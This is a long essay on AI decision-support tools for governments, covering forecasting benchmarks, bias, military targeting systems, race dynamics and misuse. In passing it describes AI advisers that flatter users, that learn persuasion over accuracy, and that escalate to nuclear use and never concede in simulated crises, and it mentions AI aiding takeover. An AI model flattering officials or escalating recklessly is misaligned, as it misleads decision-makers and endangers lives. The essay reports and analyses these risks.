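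Larger proposals may have to wait for a crisis or a change of leadership. One of the intelligence officials thought agencies generally look for new methods only after a disaster like the attacks of 11 September 2001. The US government revived its safety review for AI models only after Mythos alarmed officials. Sometimes a conversation is enough. Bowerman repeats a story about scientists who had wanted for some time to monitor ocean currents in the North Atlantic but got the money only after one of them mentioned the danger to Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister. Researchers checking on that proposal a year or two after the scientists first made it might well have recorded it as a failure.

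## What do AI tools change?

Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, as the blogger Scott Alexander points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026). An AI forecaster can answer the same question at any hour for very little money. AI tools change how analysis reaches officials, who controls it and what can go wrong with it, but cheap analysis doesn't give a minister the will to act on it.

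### Five kinds of tool

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe AI tools that help people understand what is happening and others that help them cooperate. Five kinds are directly relevant to government decisions.

| Tool | What it would do | Failure it might prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Estimate how likely events are, including the arrival of new technologies | Officials see a problem too late |
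| Fact-checking | Check claims and rate how reliable other sources are | People trust the wrong source |
| Advice | Help leaders make sense of a fast-changing situation | A leader makes a catastrophic decision in confusion |
| Negotiation | Search for agreements that every side prefers, while keeping each side's information private | Talks run out of time or miss a possible deal |
| Verification | Monitor whether the parties to a treaty obey it | Parties reject a good deal because they don't trust each other |

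AI tools for negotiation and verification could help where forecasts cannot. In the earlier model of a race between two countries, governments that both prefer to slow down will still race if neither trusts the other to slow down too. An AI inspector that checked data centres and reported only breaches of an agreement to slow down could create some of that trust without exposing either side's secrets.

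Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that such tools could also help a small clique gain and keep power. A tool for making binding commitments could let someone extort others with credible threats. Binding agreements could also cause lock-in, where an early decision makes a better one much harder to reach later. AI forecasters already compete in public tournaments, but AI treaty inspectors are still a proposal.

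### From question to recommendation

Suppose a health minister has to decide whether to make DNA-synthesis companies screen their orders, and an aide asks an AI decision tool how likely an engineered outbreak is in the next five years. This is the wrong question, because the minister needs to know how much the rule would change that likelihood. A good tool might point this out, but a worse one will just give the estimate the aide asked for.

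To gather evidence, the tool breaks the question into smaller ones, searches for documents on each, and keeps those that seem relevant and recent. Cassi AI's forecasting system works roughly this way, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The most important facts, such as how many suspicious orders companies receive now, may be secret or unpublished. The tool may also pick up false documents, including some that an adversary published to mislead it.

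Several models then each estimate a probability, and another model reviews their reasoning and makes a final forecast. A subtler error at this stage is to give the minister a conditional forecast, which estimates how likely an outbreak is if the government adopts the rule. The minister needs a causal forecast, which estimates how much the rule itself changes that likelihood. Outbreaks can be more likely when the rule is adopted even if the rule reduces the risk, because governments tend to adopt such rules when they are already alarmed. The figures below are invented.

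| | Chance of an outbreak with the rule | Chance of an outbreak without it | Chance that the government adopts the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious new threat appears | 6% | 8% | 80% |
| No such threat appears | 1.5% | 2% | 20% |

The rule cuts the risk by a quarter in both cases. But if the two cases are equally likely, a perfectly accurate conditional forecast would give a 5.1% chance of an outbreak with the rule and a 3.2% chance without it. A minister who mistook this for a causal forecast would conclude that the rule raises the risk, and reject it.

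A tool can correct the error by making a separate forecast for each case. Ten yes-or-no factors would require 1,024 forecasts, which is far too many for a human team, but an AI system could make them with only some extra computing. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something like this, but knows of no studies of how well it works.

The final step is a recommendation, which depends on values as well as probabilities. The tool has to weigh lives against costs to companies, and the aide may not notice how it does so. The tool may also leave out an option, such as exempting small laboratories for the first year. If the aide's wording suggests that the minister dislikes regulation, a model that tells users what they want to hear may adjust its advice to match. Public tournaments test only the forecasting step, on which AI systems have improved very quickly.

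### AI forecasters against skilled humans

In 2022, Woodside and Hendrycks thought this kind of forecasting was fairly far beyond what models could do. The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best humans on many short-term questions.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won.

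| Season | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) that the latest gap between the bots and the professionals is far too small to distinguish from luck. For the spring, *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95% confidence interval of −4.9 to 2.4, so the bots may have been a little ahead or somewhat behind. The best individual humans still have an edge, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer. The choice of bot also matters a great deal, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1.

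The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. On its ForecastBench test, it found no clear difference in accuracy between superforecasters and AI systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. On questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

This comparison is weaker than Metaculus's, because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and relies on statistical adjustments to compare them with later AI forecasts. According to *The Copier Line*, the human score is based on only 57 market questions and 521 questions about data series. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams usually do better. It also points out that forecasts from an older model, GPT-4.5, had a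 correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen.

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in these objections. But the objection about copying market prices is important for governments, because a minister's question about an unpublished rule will rarely have a market price to copy. Some AI systems seem to improve on market prices. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander reports meeting a founder who said his system had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months, which it could not have done by copying prices. However, the founder may have been lucky, and founders who were unlucky are less likely to share their results.

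Some sceptics have changed their minds. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions. A year later, AI systems held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament that humans also entered. De Neufville, who has been working with an AI forecasting company, concluded in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI systems were now close to human performance.

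The remaining weaknesses of AI systems affect the questions that existential-risk researchers would most like to answer. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts told him in November 2026 that the systems still did worse than top superforecasters on conditional questions.

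Both human and AI forecasters also keep underestimating progress in AI, though some experts doubt that the error is systematic. In the summer of 2026, forecasters of both kinds gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, which are famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, but it has already solved one. An official can reasonably ask a good AI forecaster whether a war will spread this winter, but has much less reason to trust its estimate of what an AI law would do over ten years.

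### How governments use AI

The US government has adopted AI more slowly than business has. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) reports that private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely to involve AI as public-sector ones. It attributes the gap to a shortage of technical staff, old computer systems, complicated procurement, legal requirements, and weak incentives for officials to try new things. The Department of Defense accounted for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts. From 2023 to 2024, civilian agencies more than doubled the number of AI uses they disclosed, and the total has probably grown since.

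In Britain, 37% of government departments were using AI in 2024 and about as many were piloting or planning it, according to a Cabinet Office report that Pérez-Ortiz cites in *From Prediction to Foresight* (2024). One tool, Redbox, helped streamline work for ministers. Another, Consult, analyses responses to public consultations. The government says Consult sped up the analysis of more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water sector, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026).

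There is less evidence that chatbots influence ministers directly. Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary until September 2025, asked ChatGPT for policy advice and podcasts to appear on. His successor, Liz Kendall, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had not used any chatbot for ministerial business, according to the government's reply to a freedom of information request made in April 2026. A spokesperson added that AI tools support the work the two ministers direct.

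A chatbot can affect a minister's decision even if the minister never uses one. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* gives the example of an official who asks a chatbot to summarise a complicated policy area. The summary leaves some things out, and the official may pass it on without knowing what is missing. AlgorithmWatch also discusses the suspicion that a chatbot suggested the formula behind US tariffs, but admits that nobody can prove it.

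### New gatekeepers

AI tools can bring existential-risk research to officials who would never agree to meet a researcher. An aide preparing a briefing might get an answer that draws on a researcher's paper, even if the two have never heard of each other. But this only happens if the aide thinks to ask the question and the department allows the tool.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a department allows a particular tool, a 20% chance that someone there asks it about the relevant danger before the decision, and a 50% chance that the answer includes the right warning. The warning then has a 3% chance of arriving in time, compared with the 5% assumed earlier for an unsolicited email. But a researcher has to write a new analysis for each decision, whereas a hundred departments can use the same tool for different questions. On these invented figures, about three of them would get the warning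 they needed.

Procurement offices decide which tools officials may use. The Scottish Government's *Use of large language models and ChatGPT in the public sector* lists Microsoft Copilot Chat as available to all the government's staff and as its preferred general-purpose tool. A non-profit with a better AI adviser on biological risks would have to get through bidding and security rules that favour large suppliers, and then persuade staff to switch from the tool already on their computers. Forethought recommends that US agencies accept each other's approvals of AI systems. This would help a small supplier that wins its first approval, but it would also help the large companies that already have one.

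AI companies are gatekeepers too, because specialised tools often run on their models. A company can raise its prices, withdraw a model or change how the model answers questions about AI regulation. Forethought warns that suppliers could use their position to escape oversight and influence policy, especially if a government has few experts of its own and no alternative product. Researchers who want to influence policy may now need to meet with a software company instead of a minister.

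### Trust and bias

Officials can trust a tool too little as well as too much. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem for two British intelligence bodies, using interviews, focus groups and an exercise with senior officials. Sensibly, the officials trusted AI more to identify events than to explain their causes, and trusted its findings more when other sources agreed.

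However, the officials' technical knowledge varied greatly, and they wanted a high level of assurance before basing a decision on AI. Hughes and colleagues recommend a formal accreditation programme for AI systems in intelligence work, and short expert briefings before high-stakes decisions. They think officials may want less assurance as they get used to AI, but familiarity is a poor reason to trust a system, because one that has written a hundred good summaries of parliamentary debates may still be bad at judging a rival's nuclear intentions.

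Developers' interests are harder to guard against. Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, hopes that trusted AI advisers could help governments recognise existential risks and agree on a response, but he also observes that many AI companies have a strong incentive to steer advisers subtly away from concerns about catastrophe. A model might, for example, describe a licensing law accurately but always start with its costs, giving officials in dozens of governments the same slant. AlgorithmWatch's *Summary* warns that models' biases could enter legislation in this way.

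Officials can reduce the danger by putting the same question to several companies' models and keeping the answers. In June 2026 someone asked New Zealand's Public Service Commission for the Copilot and ChatGPT transcripts of staff who had contributed to advice to a minister about AI (Public Service Commission, *Official Information Request*, 2026). Such transcripts would help outsiders look for bias, though the request does not show that staff used chatbots for this advice.

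Existential-risk researchers could introduce their own bias. Goldhaber argues that nobody should build an adviser to promote a particular policy, even a halt to superintelligence, because people would have no reason to trust it. A group that campaigns for a halt would therefore be a poor choice to build a government's general adviser on AI.

### Advice that nobody can check quickly

If developers train an AI system on whether people approve of its answers, it may learn to be persuasive instead of right. People can check an election forecast soon after the vote, but they won't know for decades whether the system's advice on a 50-year treaty was right.

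In *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI*, an interview by Rob Wiblin, the researcher Carl Shulman describes what might happen if people solved this problem. If tests and methods for examining how models work could show which AI systems have better judgement than any human, and everyone could see those systems' advice, officials would find it hard to ignore. A minister who rejected the advice and turned out to be wrong might look as irresponsible as a company head who had falsified the accounts.

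Shulman applies this to COVID-19. AI advisers would have urged officials in Wuhan to report unexplained illnesses and begin quarantines. They would have told President Trump that getting vaccines out sooner would help his re-election. A politician could also have cited the advice to deflect blame if an expensive vaccine had failed.

But the example assumes everyone agrees the advisers are reliable, which is the hardest part. For causal forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute is trying a partial solution with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play the rest many times, which shows what the decision caused. Skill at Freeciv may not carry over to real policy, but the experiment could show which systems confuse causes with coincidences.

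### Faster progress in dangerous capabilities

Work on decision tools could also bring dangerous AI systems sooner. 80,000 Hours says that successful tools might attract more money and interest to AI, and that systems that forecast well might also become better at planning, which could help AI take power from humans.

80,000 Hours replies that a few projects add very little to the billions of dollars already going into AI. It also recommends safer tools, such as fact-checkers, and thinks that better decisions could be worth speeding up AI somewhat. The point about money is convincing for a small non-profit. The advice about safer tools is harder to follow, because a minister in a crisis is likely to want forecasts and strategic advice more than a fact-checker.

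Tests pose a similar problem. Developers use them as targets, so a test of strategic advice might encourage them to build models that are better at strategy. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt therefore prefer tests that reward the useful skill without improving many others. For example, testing whether a model can identify an option missing from a ministerial briefing is probably safer than rewarding it for outmaneuvering an opponent.

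Slow adoption has dangers too. Forethought expects that a government that delays using AI may rush to adopt it in a crisis, when it has less time for testing and less bargaining power with suppliers. Gradual adoption would give staff time to learn where the systems fail. Forethought concedes that it could also make officials complacent, and that other countries might see it as a threat and adopt AI faster themselves.

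### Military decision-support systems

These dangers are greatest in war, when officers have little time and mistakes can kill people. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe how a military system might combine intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets, with an estimate of civilian harm for each. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. If the target is about to move, the system may propose a weapon that is already nearby but has a larger blast. A commander still has to approve the strike, but the system has already narrowed the options.

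The US armed forces use such systems, most recently in Iran. Rosen and Anderson-Samways complain that the main US directive on autonomous weapons excludes them on the assumption that a system which only advises leaves human judgement intact. That assumption fails if officers stop checking the advice. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong. Officers who check every target and catch 80% of the mistakes will miss 10. If they trust the system and check only one in five, they will miss about 42, even though a human has approved every strike.

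Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested how language models behave in simulated nuclear crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, 18 against each other and three against copies of themselves. In each of the 329 turns, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move. Each then announced what it intended to do and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The game occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one to represent an accident.

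| Model | Reached use of tactical nuclear weapons | Reached threats of strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each percentage is based on only 14 appearances, so 7% is one game. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident made an already extreme choice worse. It was much more aggressive under a deadline, using tactical nuclear weapons in all eight appearances with a deadline and in one of the six without. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

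The models played leaders in an invented crisis rather than advising real ones. All the players were models, so the experiment does not show whether people would have done better. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to isolate. Companies have also released newer models since. Even so, leaders are most likely to want a fast adviser when time is short, which is when GPT-5.2 became most dangerous. An adviser that never considers a concession would have been little use to Kennedy, who agreed to remove US missiles from Turkey to help end the Cuban missile crisis.

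### What outside researchers could add

Companies may build the profitable tools anyway, but they have less reason to publish tests that make their products look bad. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is a good template for outside testing. The team came from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear crises, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Eight AI models answered every version of each scenario five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

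In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Seven of the eight models chose these options most often when advising North Korea. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis prompts, so an official who asked a model the same question twice might get different recommendations. The scenarios have no correct answers, so the test measures the models' tendencies, not the quality of their advice. Jensen and colleagues published their data.

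Researchers could also supply data that companies have little reason to collect. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest datasets of identified errors, which developers could use to build systems that help people avoid big mistakes. One entry might record the CIA's estimate of Soviet troops in Cuba, the evidence analysts had at the time and the true number. Existential-risk researchers already study such cases, but someone would have to put them into a form developers can use.

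There is also no independent test based on the questions officials actually ask. Good Judgment has called for a continuing competition between humans and AI systems, with questions from public and private decision-makers and a range of deadlines. Existential-risk researchers could contribute questions about how particular policies would affect the risk of a pandemic or an AI accident. The questions with the longest deadlines would take years to score, which is a good reason to start soon.

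Legislatures and watchdogs may need the most help, since defence ministries can afford their own tools while a British MP has only a few staff. Forethought imagines one tool that could check whether a proposed law conflicts with existing ones and look for compromises between interested groups. Another could find signs of waste or corruption and report them to the right committee. 80,000 Hours argues that wide access to such tools could prevent any one group from gaining a dangerous advantage. A parliamentary library could buy a single approved tool for every member, so a small non-profit would not have to sell it to hundreds of offices.

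Some researchers could prepare to help without building anything. Forethought suggests organising emergency teams of AI experts who could join the US government at short notice if a crisis pushed it to adopt AI quickly. These teams would be more useful if they already knew which AI systems change their advice under a deadline.

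## Could governments use the help to do harm?

Getting officials to follow advice is worthwhile only if they do something good with it. Advice can also increase existential risk. It might make a dangerous technology look worth having, help a government with harmful aims, or make officials feel safer than they are.

### Warnings that start races

Suppose a researcher tells a defence minister that superintelligence might kill everyone, and that the first country to control it could dominate all the others. The researcher hopes the minister will want to slow its development. But a minister who had never thought about superintelligence may remember the prospect of dominance better than the danger, and ask how soon their own country could build it.

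In the earlier model of a race between two countries, winning is worth 100 to a government and an agreed slowdown is worth 80. If the government puts the risk of takeover at 30%, racing is worth 70, so it holds back if its rival does. If the briefing also persuades the government that winning is worth 130, the value of racing rises to 91, and the government races even though it believes the warning.

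The best-known example is the letter Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939. Einstein wrote it with the help of Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction six years earlier. Scientists in Berlin had recently discovered how to split uranium atoms, and Szilard feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first.

Einstein (1939), in *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, expected a chain reaction in the immediate future, but called a powerful bomb "much less certain" and thought it might be too heavy for an aircraft. He suggested that Roosevelt appoint a trusted person to keep in touch with the physicists, advise government departments, secure uranium ore and help raise money for experiments, partly from private donors. He did not ask the government to build a bomb. He also reported that Germany had stopped selling uranium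 from the Czech mines it had taken over.

Roosevelt's response was modest too. According to OSTI's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*, a US Department of Energy history, his informal adviser Alexander Sachs told him about the letter on 11 October, and Roosevelt worried about finding the money. Sachs persuaded him at breakfast the next day, and by 19 October Roosevelt had set up a committee to study uranium. The government's first payment, in February 1940, was $6,000, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

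Accounts differ on what the Einstein-Szilard letter caused. *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2017) says that it led to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In *A bomb without Einstein?* (2014), the historian Alex Wellerstein doubts that much would have changed without it. Roosevelt had already heard about nuclear fission from others, and by early 1941 the committee he formed after the letter had concluded that a bomb was possible but unlikely to be ready soon. A study by Katja Grace, summarised in MIRI's *New report* (2015), found that the letter led to the committee, but that the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of work on the bomb.

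Wellerstein traces the acceleration to Britain, where the MAUD Committee had found that a bomb would be much easier to build than the Americans thought. The committee sent the physicist Mark Oliphant to make sure the Americans understood this. In late 1941 the science administrator Vannevar Bush and several colleagues took the work away from Roosevelt's committee and sped it up.

The MAUD Committee's finding was expert advice too. If Wellerstein is right, the committee's technical assessment that the bomb was practical had far more effect than Einstein's letter warning that one might be possible, which achieved little. A researcher who tells officials that a weapon will be easier to build than they think is therefore probably more likely to start a race than one who tells them it may be possible.

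### Races against nobody

The Americans were not in a close race with Germany. In 1942 the Nazis decided against a large atomic programme, partly because they expected it to take three or four years and needed the materials and workers elsewhere. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on the lessons for AI, argues that the scientists who promoted and joined the Manhattan Project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. That estimate covers everything the scientists did, not just the letter, so it is compatible with Wellerstein's view. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*, Einstein later said that if he had known Germany would fail, "I would have never lifted a finger".

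The essay finds the same pattern in other periods.

| Period | What officials feared | What was true | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939–45 | Germany would build an atomic bomb first | Germany had no serious programme | The US built the bomb |
| 1954–57 | The Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range bombers | It had 30 M-4 bombers in 1956 | The US expanded its fleet to more than 2,500 |
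| 1957–61 | The Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles | It had four | The US rushed to build its own |
| 1970s | The US would cheat on the treaty banning biological weapons | The US had ended its programme | The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history |

The essay covers these cases because they were mistakes, so they don't show how often fears of a race are wrong. It also mentions an error in the other direction. The US expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but the Soviets tested one in 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Szilard could not have known in 1939 what Germany would decide in 1942, and a German monopoly on the bomb would have been disastrous, so supporting the letter was probably reasonable.

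Better analysis might have prevented some of these races. In 1961 US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles and the US about 40. Daniel Ellsberg, who had been working at RAND on how to survive a Soviet first strike, realised that the new figures contradicted nearly all the secret studies he had read.

A government can do harm even with accurate information. In October 1961 a US official, Roswell Gilpatric, told the Soviet Union in a speech that Washington knew its claims about missiles were false. He spoke days after the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had withdrawn an ultimatum about Germany. *Are you really in a race?* suggests that the Soviets took the speech as a deliberate humiliation, and that it may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later.

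Researchers can reduce the danger by checking whether a rival is racing before warning officials, and by saying how sure they are. Keeping technical details secret is harder. Szilard persuaded other physicists to withhold many sensitive results, but the effort largely collapsed when the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie published a paper on the neutrons that fission releases. According to MIRI, that paper led several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes.

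The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) advises people to treat the history of the atomic bomb as a useful but imperfect guide to AI. One difference is that the largest governments already see AI as worth competing for, so another briefing about its power will do little to intensify the race. A briefing on a technology that few officials have heard of could do much more to encourage a race.

### Did warnings about AI create AI companies?

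The AI researcher Richard Ngo discusses this problem more generally in his essay *On Pessimization*. He uses "pessimization" to mean achieving the opposite of one's goal. An enemy may cause this on purpose, or a group may sabotage itself, perhaps because its members would lose status if they solved the problem. The kind most relevant to decision support is what Ngo calls indirect pessimization, where people who care about a goal create ideas or tools that help others bring about the opposite.

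For example, a campaign against mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules) might give someone the idea of making it. A system for deflecting asteroids from Earth could also steer one towards it. Dangerous asteroids hit Earth so rarely that Ngo thinks misuse would be the more likely cause of an impact.

Ngo argues that something similar happened with AI. Early AI safety advocates convinced many people that very capable AI was coming and would be dangerous, but they had few useful suggestions about what to do. Much of the resulting interest went into founding companies that are now racing to build such AI. Ngo also suspects that many tests for dangerous abilities will help companies develop those abilities faster.

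Many leaders of these companies did start out worried about safety, but the companies, or others like them, might have appeared anyway. *“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure*, a reply to Ngo, argues that people should compare a movement with whatever would have taken its place. It argues that without AI safety advocates, optimists about technology would probably have filled the gap and hardly noticed the danger. It concedes that the advocates underestimated how many people would hear that AI was hugely important but miss that it was a huge threat.

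Ngo agreed that his concept could demoralise people, and said that nobody should use it as a direct guide to action. Neither side has much evidence about what would have happened without the warnings. Both could be partly right, since the warnings may have inspired some people to start AI companies and others to work on making AI safe.

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* accepts part of Ngo's argument but mostly blames "awareness without asks", meaning warnings without concrete proposals. It says this matters less now because advocates have many proposals ready and some new rules, such as the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, need support.

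A proposal protects against a race only if it would reduce the risk by itself. Einstein's letter proposed securing uranium and paying for experiments, and both brought the bomb closer. One way to check a proposal is to imagine that a minister remembers it but forgets the warning. A minister who remembers only "set up inspections of large data centres" will probably do some good, but one who remembers only "make sure we lead in AI" may do harm.

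### Governments with harmful aims

Better decision-making can also help institutions pursue bad goals more effectively. Lizka V's formula showed this with two ministries with opposite aims. Ian David Moss, a co-founder of the Effective Institutions Project, has described how it could happen even when nobody intends harm. An institution that cares too little about people outside it may use its improved decision-making to benefit some of its own stakeholders while making the world worse.

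For example, a trade ministry that learns to forecast how other countries will negotiate could use its forecasts to weaken an AI safety treaty that would cost its own companies money. Moss thinks reformers can manage such risks if they choose their opportunities carefully and work with people who know the institution well, but he expects this one to be a major concern in some settings.

Forethought is more worried in *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026). It expects governments to use the most powerful AI systems in the armed forces, intelligence, surveillance and law enforcement, where outsiders can already see very little. Contracts often forbid AI companies from keeping data on how governments use their models, and legislatures often lack access and staff. Forethought considers the danger of government misuse about as important as the danger that AI systems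 pursue their own goals, because an AI system that obeys its user perfectly would obey even a user staging a coup.

Today a leader who gives an unlawful order needs many people to carry it out. Forethought cites South Korea's 2024 constitutional crisis, when several military commanders refused orders. Suppose an order to arrest opposition politicians needs 20 officials, and each has a 10% chance of refusing or exposing it. The chance that all 20 cooperate is about 12%. If AI systems do the work of 15 of them, the chance that the other five all cooperate is 59%. Real refusals are not independent, because officials influence each other, but needing fewer officials would still make it more likely that they all cooperate.

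This argument is strongest against systems that do an official's job, and weaker against advice. A report on pandemics does not replace any official who might refuse an order, but a tool that lists suspects, drafts warrants and decides whom to watch could replace many, even if its makers call it decision support.

Forethought proposes that governments keep full records of their AI use, that automatic systems report suspicious behaviour to courts or congressional committees, and that national security whistleblowers be able to speak to Congress. It also wants developers to train government AI systems to obey the law as well as their instructions, although nobody has settled which laws this should cover or how a system should interpret them. Forethought admits that some rules would slow AI adoption, which could put a democracy at a disadvantage against foreign rivals.

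Existential-risk researchers can guard against misuse by choosing whom they help. For example, giving a forecasting tool to a legislature or auditor rather than the interior ministry strengthens the government's critics instead of the government. But once researchers publish the tool, they may no longer be able to choose who uses it.

### Are most harmful decisions mistakes?

The main counterargument is that governments do most of their catastrophic harm by accident. In one version, Finnveden thinks powerful people mostly don't want an AI takeover. In another, Woodside and Hendrycks think leaders make their worst errors in fast-moving crises. The mistaken arms races also support this argument, since the US and the Soviet Union both spent heavily to counter threats that didn't exist.

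Suppose that 80% of the existential risk from government decisions comes from mistakes and 20% from deliberate choices. A tool that prevents a tenth of the mistakes removes 8% of the total risk. If it also increases the risk from deliberate choices by a tenth, it adds 2%, so the total still falls by 6%. On these figures, the tool would have to increase the risk from deliberate choices by more than 40% to raise the total.

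How much of the harm comes from mistakes rather than deliberate choices depends on the risk. Almost nobody would choose a nuclear war or an AI takeover, so better information should mostly reduce those risks. But coups are deliberate, and information that helps plotters succeed makes them more likely. A permanent dictatorship could count as an existential catastrophe, because it might destroy humanity's prospects even without killing anyone. The argument that most harm is accidental offers little reassurance about that risk.

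An institution's aims can also change after it receives help. A forecasting unit that advises a democratic government will still be there if the next leader wants to stay in power illegally, so its designers should ask what a much worse government could do with it.

### False confidence

Decision support can harm even a well-meaning government if officials trust it too much. In *Antifragile*, which Woodside and Hendrycks cite, Taleb argues that forecasts give people a false sense of security and that relying on them makes people more vulnerable to rare disasters. This can happen because a good forecast of ordinary conditions encourages people to give up protections they would need in extraordinary ones.

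For example, suppose a health service keeps 1,000 spare hospital beds, and each costs $100,000 a year. An excellent model predicts that it will need no more than 200, so the service closes 800 and saves $80 million a year. The model is right for 99 years, and the savings reach about $8 billion. In the hundredth year an epidemic fills the remaining beds, and ten people die for each bed that was closed. If the government values a life at $5 million, the 8,000 deaths amount to a loss of $40 billion, about five times what the service saved.

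For almost a century, anyone who checked the model's record would have found no errors. Woodside and Hendrycks note that testing whether AI systems can forecast rare disasters would take decades of historical data, and even that data may include few or none of the disasters that matter most.

The danger comes from using a forecast of the most likely outcome to decide how much protection to keep. Forecasters can reduce it by estimating the worst year in a hundred as well as the average year, and by saying which kinds of event their model leaves out. Giving up forecasts would not solve the problem, because a health service without a model still has to decide how many beds to keep, and its managers may assume that next year will be like last year.

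### New York's fire stations

Between 1963 and 1968, the number of fire alarms in New York City rose from 116,000 a year to 227,000, while the number of firefighters and engines hardly changed. *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (Green and Kolesar, 2004) describes how the city hired RAND to help with the crisis. Kolesar was on the RAND team.

The team did much that outside advisers should do. Its members went to fires, slept in fire stations and spent months cleaning up the department's records. Nobody in the department knew how fast fire engines travelled, so the team measured it, although some firefighters threw the stopwatches against the wall.

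The team judged the department mainly by how long engines took to arrive. It found that the average distance an engine travels is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of fire companies (crews with their own engine or ladder truck), so having four times as many companies in an area halves the average distance. RAND's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974) added the size of the area, the number of alarms and the time companies spend on each one.

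According to the UFOA, the union for the city's fire officers, the researchers looked for areas where response times were good enough that the city could close a company and still match the times in other areas with similar hazards. In an article quoted in *Why the Bronx Burned in the 1970s*, the journalist Joe Flood says the department then listed the companies that went out least often and whose closure would delay responses least. He says senior chiefs removed some because of things missing from the data, such as a nearby hospital or gas tanks.

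In November 1972 New York City closed six of its 375 fire companies and moved seven others, according to *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*. In areas with many fires, it also began sending fewer companies in its first response to alarms that seemed less serious. Green and Kolesar report savings of $5 million a year from a $375 million budget.

The team knew that response time is only a stand-in for what matters, which is how many people die and how many buildings burn. *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations* (Carter and Ignall, 1970) discusses both the use of such stand-ins and the difficulty of handling rare events such as deaths.

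Average response times can also look acceptable when responses on the worst nights are getting much slower, even in a model like RAND's that allowed for busy companies. Under the square-root rule, closing one of 16 companies in an area increases the average distance by about 3%. But on a night when 12 companies are already fighting fires, the closure leaves three available instead of four, and the distance rises by 15%.

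Critics say the models left out more than this. Segregation by Design's *The Bronx* says that RAND ignored the river between Harlem and the South Bronx when it estimated how quickly engines from one could reach the other. Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, who study disease in cities, argue in *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (2017) that fires in poor areas spread like an infection, because fires and abandoned buildings led to more of both. If so, a slow response could damage much more of a neighbourhood than one building, and a measure of arrival times would not show that damage.

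They also cite a 1970 report by Charles Kirby, the fire chief for the South Bronx. The city had opened 16 new fire companies in poor neighbourhoods in 1968, after pressure from the fire unions. Kirby expected the ones in the Bronx to absorb much of the coming rise in fires and give the city time to deal with the causes.

### What remains disputed

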